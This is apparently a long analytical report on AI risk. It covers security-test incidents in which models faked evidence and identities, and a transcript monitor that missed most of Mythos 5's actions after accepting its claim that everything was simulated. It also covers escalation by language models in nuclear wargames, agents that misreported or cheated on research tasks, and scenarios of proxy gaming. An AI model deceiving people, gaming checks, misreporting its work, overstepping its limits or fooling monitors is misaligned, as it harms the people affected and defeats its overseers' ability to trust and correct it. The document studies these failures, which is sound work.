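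The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)), and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. "Persistence" describes this case poorly, because nothing was blocking the model and it could have chosen a harmless task instead of making up evidence in a murder case.

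### The evidence against scheming

In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies of Claude and no attempt by the models to hide their actions. The evidence on goals is the most persuasive. Even Mythos 5's search for money was a step towards the flag. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was no longer there. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times without any such offer. A schemer that wanted access to outside systems for its own purposes would have had a reason to continue.

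The lack of coordination is weaker evidence, because each run involved a single copy with little opportunity to contact others.

In the AISI incident, however, Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a software maintainer, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). But the deception was a means of completing the task, like CICERO's lies to England in its game of Diplomacy, and nothing suggests that the model planned to seek power afterwards. The findings on goals and concealment rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic had trusted too much in July. Even so, scheming remains a poor explanation, because a schemer would gain little from a conspicuous attack that PyPI shut down within an hour.

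Biased reasoning can defeat oversight even when the model doesn't intend it to. Anthropic found that its product classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, and that its newest live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But it also tested a monitor, built on Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts afterwards, and this flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a problem for Barak's proposal that AI systems monitor one another, because a monitor that isn't colluding with a model can still accept its biased reasoning and miss an attack.

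## Language models as decision-makers in simulated wars

Armed forces have long used wargames to study decisions that are too rare or too dangerous to observe, and researchers now run them with language models as the players. Unlike the security tests in which Mythos 5 treated real systems as part of an exercise, these wargames are entirely simulated. The danger is that someone will rely on a similar model in a real crisis.

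### How the games work

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first quantitative study of this kind. Eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation with its own history and goals, and some of the nations' goals conflicted. Each game simulated 14 days, one per turn.

1. Each copy received a description of the world and wrote down its private reasoning.
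2. It chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ran from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. It could also send messages.
3. A separate model summarised the consequences, which fed into the next day's prompts.

Rivera and colleagues then scored each nation's actions by severity.

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
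| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation that took one de-escalating action, one posturing action and one non-violent escalation in a day would score 14. A nuclear strike adds as much as five non-violent escalations, so the average score alone doesn't show whether a game was tense throughout or mostly calm with one nuclear strike.

All five models escalated early on, even in a neutral scenario where no attack had taken place, and none significantly de-escalated over a full game. Of the ordinary chat models, GPT-3.5 escalated the most. Its average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26, and it made roughly one nuclear attack per game across all eight nations, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks for about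 7% of its actions, once giving "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in a longer and more adversarial game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A nuclear-level choice also had a small chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one.

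| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use or higher | Games reaching a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Chose all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Never | 0% | 75% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The true rate may be lower, because he counts every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on his escalation ladder, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

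No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with circumstances. It was restrained in games with no deadline and lost to both rivals, but it crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose multiple nuclear strikes on turn 19, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets".

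The models' written reasoning resembles the literature on nuclear strategy in its talk of credibility, resolve and windows of opportunity. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once the conflict neared or passed the nuclear threshold, it often went further than it had announced. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened its opponent's cities on the same turn. Mythos 5 similarly conceded that its hacking might do harm and carried on. In both cases, the written reasoning may not have driven the decision.

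Nuclear use was rare in Rivera's games and nearly universal in Payne's, but the game also changed, so the increase doesn't show that newer models are more dangerous. Under Payne's rules, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, since the scenarios with deadlines included the ones about imminent attack and the fall of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of these threats.

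### Human experts and later tests

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

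The experts often chose aggressive actions too. Even teams that had begun with de-escalation later did so 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The models were stranger in how they reached decisions. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing all the advisers as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models chose. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often.

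The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. A model reads a scenario and recommends one option from a short list, with no turns and no winner. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. There is no human baseline, so we can't say whether experts would recommend such threats less often.

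Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested ways to make a model less escalatory, using a partial replication of Rivera's game and one small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and its nuclear attacks fell to zero. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but a test of one model is not enough to support that conclusion. They didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives, and the model still escalated over the course of the game, though less.

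### Why the models escalate

One explanation is that training has given the models a general disposition to escalate. If so, they should escalate even when it brings no advantage. The early escalation in Rivera's neutral scenario fits this, since the game had no winner and the prompt described the models' actions as having real consequences. But the models' nations had conflicting goals, and the newer models in Jensen's benchmark almost never recommended nuclear use. GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines is also hard to explain if the disposition is fixed.

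The models may instead be imitating what people write about war. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie make a similar argument in War on the Rocks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both the Rivera and Lamparth studies, told Politico, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to the hawkish American general. She said her team doesn't really know why (The Decoder).

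The best evidence for imitation comes from changing the language a model reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises a nuclear power that is already certain to beat an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, but in only 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral concerns that the prompt had left out. This suggests that the model draws on different associations in each language, perhaps because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more often about their victims. GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time in any language, so the effect is far from universal. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, one with many additional accounts of crises that ended peacefully, and compare how they play.

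Another possibility is that the models are playing to win. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but would make the decision when it was framed as a move in a board game. His prompt told them that their leadership expected them to win, and launching guaranteed a win. A model that launches under those instructions has arguably done what it was asked. The failure would come if an officer described a real crisis in similar terms and the model pursued victory without weighing what any sane commander would take for granted.

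Researchers could test this by keeping the story and changing the rules to reward concessions. Researchers did something similar in newer runs described in War on the Rocks. The models took peaceful ways out until the researchers changed the game, which led them to suggest that objectives matter more than disposition. This is suggestive at best, because they had only three cases with a few runs each.

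Some of the escalation also comes from inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts produced 78% of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek's model. But Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) also found large inconsistencies when models wrote their own recommendations, so the multiple-choice format isn't the only cause.

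The models in Payne's games made about 650 choices and never conceded. Picking at random from the 30 options would have produced roughly 170 concessions, so inconsistency can't explain why the errors were all in the same direction. Playing to win could explain it, because a concession loses ground under his rules. Imitation could too, if strategists seldom write approvingly about giving in.

Overall, the evidence suggests that models respond strongly to the objectives and framing they receive, and that they borrow their moves from writing about strategy. This behaviour does not require a hidden goal. The models in Payne's games constantly deceived their opponents, but they did so to win the game they had been given, much as CICERO did in Diplomacy.

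### Military use in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Elbaum and Panter wrote that American national security agencies had begun using language models, and that developers were building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. By February 2026, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

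Claude was already in such systems. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain about the military's work with all four companies.

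A language model with access to a classified network might summarise intelligence, draft plans or help to choose targets, and these uses need very different amounts of human review. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Targeting software does not have to use a language model, though. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, began as a tool for analysing drone imagery. To show that a language model contributed to a particular strike, an investigator would need to know what it recommended, who checked the recommendation and whether they would have acted differently without it.

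Commitments on nuclear weapons are clearer. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. Those commitments still allow a model to prepare the assessments and options that leaders choose from.

### How advice could lead to war

In a hypothetical case, two navies collide in a disputed strait. One side's staff have twenty minutes to brief their president, so they ask a language model for three courses of action. It offers a show of force, a missile strike on a naval base and a nuclear warning, and the president picks the show of force as the moderate choice. A human made the decision, but only from the model's options, which did not include withdrawal.

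Short deadlines could make this worse because they leave people less time to check the advice. They may also make the advice more extreme, judging by GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations with a related pattern. Nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war, although it usually stayed limited.

People may also defer to the model. Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers could come to carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation, which would effectively leave the model in charge. Rautenbach raises the same concern about automation and complacency in *Play to prevent*. Deference is especially risky when the model's answers vary between runs. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. But if ten officers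 each ask once, independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will see it (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), and that officer will have no way of knowing that the answer was unusual.

Both sides might also consult similar models. This is already plausible, since Anthropic has reported that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target American naval forces (CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*). Similar models could share a flaw, such as treating every concession as a disaster. In Payne's games between copies of the same model, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These results suggest that the outcome depends on the model, but each model played only one such game, so either result could be a fluke.

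### Do simulations predict real advice?

There are good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to real crises. A real adviser can ask for more information, consult allies or suggest a private message to the other side, and most of these games allow little of that. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that even a short instruction can make a large difference. None of the studies tested whether people would follow a model's advice.

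Wargames with human players are artificial too, and armed forces still learn from them. This supports using simulations to find problems, but not treating 95% or 2% as a forecast. The models' sensitivity is a stronger reason to take the simulations seriously. If a deadline, a different language or the name of the country can change the advice, a model that seems restrained in testing may not stay restrained in a crisis. In Jensen's benchmark, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But the earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended more escalation for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia, so developers can't assume that the next generation of models will have the same biases.

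A better test would put officers in a realistic simulated crisis and randomly assign them to work with or without the system they would actually use. If those with the model escalated more, or missed a way out that the others found, that result would be much stronger evidence of danger than any game between models. Some runs should include planted bad advice and vary the time limit, since officers with five minutes to decide may accept advice they would reject if they had an hour.

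## AI systems that do AI research, including safety research

A model that does AI research can affect every later system, because its code, experiments and safety tests help a company decide how to train the next model and whether to release it. Companies have begun to use models for AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

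Some of this research is easy to check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes an agent that spent about two days trying some 700 changes to the training code of a small language model. About 20 worked, and together they cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by about 11%. The rest did no harm, because a timed training run showed within minutes that each one didn't work.

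Safety research seldom has a test like that. A company can't put a new model in charge of something dangerous to see whether it causes a disaster. It relies on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal activity and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, and someone has to judge what the results imply. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that people make systematic errors when judging them. A fault in this work may stay hidden until the company has acted on its conclusions.

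### Apparent-success-seeking

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes how AI agents behaved when he gave them large, difficult projects. He mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They listed at length what they had done but said little or nothing about what they had left out. They were most likely to skip the trickier parts whose absence nobody would immediately notice.

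In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could switch between tasks and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program never used them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

Greenblatt gave the agents a checklist and ran a program that kept them working until they wrote a sentence declaring every item complete. The agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false, and they also cited time limits that didn't exist. On certain very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, usually without making this clear in its report.

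Using other copies of the model as reviewers helped, but not reliably. Greenblatt once had several agents work in parallel on raising a score, then asked another agent to merge their methods and describe the differences. The merging agent didn't mention that one method had earned its score by blatant cheating, although it immediately acknowledged this when he asked. Reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, but even then they occasionally accepted a worker's write-up that wrongly presented the work as sound. The Opus 4.8 monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulated internet failed in much the same way.

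Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that across many kinds of task the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, helped by motivated reasoning, and doesn't think it reflects a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. The agents' candour when questioned directly fits this view. It also counts against a pure capability error, since an agent that can immediately list what it skipped had the information it needed to write an honest report.

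He mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. Suppose, for example, that the last part of a research task is an experiment the agent can get right 40% of the time. A report that looks complete earns 1 point, and a report with a visible failure or gap earns 0.5.

- If the agent attempts the experiment and reports the result honestly, it earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 on average.
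- If it skips the experiment without saying so, and graders notice 20% of the time, it earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

Under these rules, an agent scores higher on average by skipping work whenever graders are less likely to notice than the agent is to fail. The incentive to skip is therefore strongest on work that is hard to do and hard to check, which is where Greenblatt saw the most trouble. Graders could punish a hidden gap more heavily than an admitted failure, but if they caught 20% of hidden gaps, the score for a caught gap would have to fall below −0.5 before honesty scored higher on average. Greenblatt inferred his explanation from the agents' behavior and didn't test it by changing how a model was rewarded.

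He expects the exact behaviour he saw to fade. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year it would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree about the answer.

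Most of this evidence comes from one person's projects, and he says the problem is probably more common in his work because he runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. People who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming would see less of it. For many of his examples, he isn't sure how much was misalignment and how much was lack of skill. One employee of an AI company, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, admitted having underestimated how misaligned current models were in this sense. The employee argued that this kind of misalignment is less adversarial than scheming and easier to detect and measure, but agreed that current models weren't aligned enough to automate safety research.

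### What controlled tests found

In two studies from later in 2026, agents worked on research projects under controlled conditions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better method of post-training. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

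Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models had reported better results, which they got by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5, which looks like progress. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own repeats.

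Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional. This was one task, but it had a known right answer, and the results from two companies' models support Greenblatt's account.

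Kirgis and colleagues got a more mixed result. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that data has changed too much for a model's predictions to be reliable. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

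The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments on rented chips, but both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small and badly designed tests, and never started over. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. The AI reviewers tended to give a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

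However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial claims, which would have been easier to sell, when the results didn't support them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught every case. This is good evidence that overselling isn't inevitable in long research projects. Opus 4.8 may have improved on the models Greenblatt used, or the instructions to double-check may have made the difference.

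Honest agents could still mislead a safety team through bad judgement. In the project on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. A reviewer called this a huge leap. Weak negative results matter more in safety assessments than in most research, because "we found no sign of deception" is often the result that lets a company go ahead. An agent that gives up on a search too early may therefore give its employers the reassurance they hope for.

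The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same faults.

In November 2026, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. That month, METR found that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

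In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on which of the model's attempts METR counted. According to R&D World, one way of counting gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of its figures robust, but it concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

### From poor safety research to a dangerous successor

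Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that the most likely path to human extinction is through "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't.

1. A company builds a model that can greatly speed up research but is not capable enough to be a catastrophic threat itself.
2. The company asks the model how to make a far more capable successor safe.
3. The model produces a convincing answer that is wrong.
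4. The safety team misses the error, partly because it can't try out the answer without building the successor.
5. The company builds the successor, which is misaligned and too capable for anyone to stop.

The successor may well scheme even if no earlier model did. Greenblatt fears a similar outcome in a future he calls "Slopolis", because he expects companies to hand nearly all safety research to AI systems, probably in a great hurry, once the systems reach a certain level of capability. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise argues that the main near-term risk comes from models that try to do well only where someone can check.

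Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe automated safety research as a leading proposal for making superintelligence safe. There is good evidence that models produce misleading work, including Greenblatt's cases and the Epoch AI test. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own figures, which show that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

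It is less clear that the work would convince people who were looking hard for errors. The agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't fool the reviewers, but the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, whereas nobody will have already solved the problem of making a superintelligence safe. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to become harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

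A safety team could also reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper it writes states its uncertainty correctly. Suppose the team writes ten papers concluding that the successor is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false in a way that makes them all wrong, that chance is at least 10%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share weights and training, and can produce far more papers than anyone can read closely.

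A commenter on Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) objects that if a model's safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for building a more capable successor should fail as well. Demski replies that researchers can quickly test the immediate effect of a proposed improvement and discard the failures, as happened with the 700 changes to the training code, while long-term effects are much harder to check. The same sloppy model could therefore contribute a lot to capabilities and little to safety. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI research advances mainly through ideas that researchers can test quickly. In the Epoch AI test, the models had a clear score to improve and still couldn't invent a method as good as SDPO. Human researchers could, however, supply the ideas that the models can't.

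The same commenter doubts that slop matters much, because people may build superintelligence whatever their AI systems tell them. Some already believe, without AI advice, that they know how to make it safe. Demski concedes that his case depends on whether developers would listen. If a company would stop when its AI said "I don't know how to make this safe", then a convincing wrong answer could cause a catastrophe. But the wrong answer changes little if the company would proceed anyway, and the main cause of any catastrophe is then the decision to proceed.

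Finally, the argument depends on the error staying hidden until it is too late. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, since a single overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. But companies usually release models in fairly small steps, and people found faults such as GPT-4o's flattery and Mythos 5's attacks in time to correct them. If the successor is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, a flawed assessment would probably lead to an incident of that size before anything worse. Small steps would help much less if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to resist correction, or if AI sped up research so much that several generations of models passed before anyone understood the first incident.

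Wentworth mostly assumes that a superintelligence would be misaligned unless someone solved hard technical problems first. Readers who expect ordinary training methods to keep working will find the path to extinction he describes much less likely, even if the research is sloppy.

### Does misalignment grow or shrink?

Wentworth's five steps involve one handover, but in practice there would probably be many. Each model would help build and test the next, so its faults could carry over. A model that accepts exaggerated reports when it grades its successor's training would teach the successor to exaggerate. One that designs a flawed safety test would pass the flaw on to all later work that relies on the test. But each generation could also find faults that the last one missed.

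In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously, following a differential equation. He thinks the rate of change is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so misalignment will either grow or shrink. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink as capabilities grow, and thinks this depends more on execution and investment than on new discoveries.

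The simplest version multiplies misalignment by a fixed number in each generation. The table below also includes a rule in which each generation removes a tenth of the faults it inherits but training adds some new ones.

| Rule for each generation | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| Multiply by 1.1 | 110% | 161% | 259% |
| Multiply by 0.9, then add 20% of the original level | 110% | 141% | 165% |

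A small difference in the multiplier therefore has a large effect after ten generations. Under the last rule, misalignment rises more and more slowly and levels off at twice its starting level, with no coincidence required, so Barak's two options aren't the only ones. After one generation, this path is indistinguishable from steady growth, so a company would need several generations of good measurements to know which one it was on.

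Barak acknowledges in a note that a single number simplifies misalignment, which has several dimensions. Suppose half of a model's faults are easy to check and shrink by 20% per generation, while the other half are hard to check and grow by 10%. After ten generations, the easy faults would have fallen by 89%, but total misalignment would have risen by 35%. A company that measured only the easy faults would believe it had nearly solved the problem.

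The multiplier also leaves out the models' capabilities. If misalignment fell by 10% per generation while the damage a typical fault could do doubled, expected damage would rise by 80% per generation. The multiplier might also change over time, staying below 1 while people can still check the work and rising above 1 once they can't.

### Will commercial pressure fix sloppy work?

Customers don't want agents that skip parts of a task and report it as finished, and neither do AI companies that use agents for their own research. Developers therefore have strong reasons to fix the problem, whatever they think about the risk of catastrophe. This is part of why Greenblatt expects the failures he saw to fade.

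Greenblatt doubts that the improvement will reach the safety research that matters most. A company could collect better training data for commercially important tasks, or break capabilities research into pieces with clear scores and train its models on those. Either would make the models much more useful without making them any better at questions that no one can easily check. But he thinks that if developers relied on methods that made good habits carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, this would probably solve most of the problem, provided that the models weren't scheming.

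Commercial pressure can also make things worse. It may have done so when Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one it had trained to accept failure. A customer who can't check an agent's work may prefer the agent that reports success.

How much commercial pressure helps depends partly on how closely capabilities research resembles safety research. The two projects that Kirgis and colleagues set were open-ended machine-learning questions. A company that wants to automate all of its research might need agents that can answer such questions well, and building them would probably help safety research too. But companies will have much less reason to build them if they can keep advancing by optimising clear scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

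Even in the better case, there would still be questions that no customer pays to have answered, such as whether a safety method will work on a model far more capable than any that exists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research that has a known answer and that the agents haven't seen. Developers could use these tests to compare how often agents mislead them on safety questions and on commercially valuable ones. If newer models misled developers less often on the commercial questions but not on the safety ones, that would support Greenblatt's view.

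## A scenario in which the economy is run on measurable proxies

AI safety research is hard to supervise partly because nobody has a good measure of its success. Much of what people want from companies and governments is hard to measure too. Several writers have imagined what could happen if AI systems ran most of the economy while people judged them by whatever was measurable. These scenarios are not forecasts. Paul Christiano, who wrote two of them, says the outcome in his second is worse than he expects.

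### What is easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many methods and keep whichever works, but someone trying to help him decide can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and increasing a person's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources.

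Organisations already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning would strengthen this tendency, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that score best. Facebook's engagement ranking is an early example. Christiano describes roughly the following course of events:

1. Companies, police forces and legislatures use AI systems to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or a low number of complaints.
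2. The systems find ways to score well without delivering what people wanted. Companies manipulate their customers, and police forces suppress complaints.
3. People notice, improve the measures and ban the worst behaviour. For a while this works.
4. The economy becomes too complicated for people to design the next repair themselves. They hand that job to AI systems, which also pursue something measurable.
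5. Large reforms meet resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple goal.

People really do get richer for a while, but they gradually lose the ability to influence where their society is heading. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

The systems in this part of the essay do not set out to take power, but quite early they work against people in a weaker sense, by deceiving customers and voters, because this is an effective way to score well. Christiano treats systems that seek influence for themselves as a separate problem in the essay's second part, though he sees no sharp distinction between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

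### Four rounds at a pump factory

An invented example shows how each repair could succeed and the owner still end up worse informed. An AI system manages a pump factory, and its developers keep training it on a score that the owner chooses. An honest plan would earn $10 million a year and score 10 under every version of the measure.

| What the score measures | Plan that scores best | Score | Real profit, after later costs | Who could find the problem |
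|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | Record sales that never took place | 16 | $9 million | An accountant, in a day |
| Audited profit, with a penalty for later corrections | Skip maintenance that the audit doesn't cover | 14 | $3 million | An engineer, in a week |
| Audited profit and the approval of AI auditors who review maintenance | Do the repairs that those auditors usually ask about and neglect the rest | 13 | $6 million | A team with its own instruments, in months |
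| All of the above, plus sensors and a second set of AI auditors | Unknown to the owner | 12 | Unknown to the owner | Perhaps another AI system |

Each repair stops the previous trick and brings the score closer to the honest 10, so the owner has good reason to think the repairs are working. By the fourth round, real profit might be $9.9 million, in which case the remaining flaw hardly matters, or the factory might be heading for an explosion. The owner can't tell which without trusting another system that was trained on a score.

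Penalties deter tricks only if people catch enough of them, which is also true for research agents that skip part of a task. If a trick adds $6 million to the score and people understand the factory so poorly that they catch only 2% of tricks, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million to deter it. No penalty will deter a trick that nobody will ever recognise.

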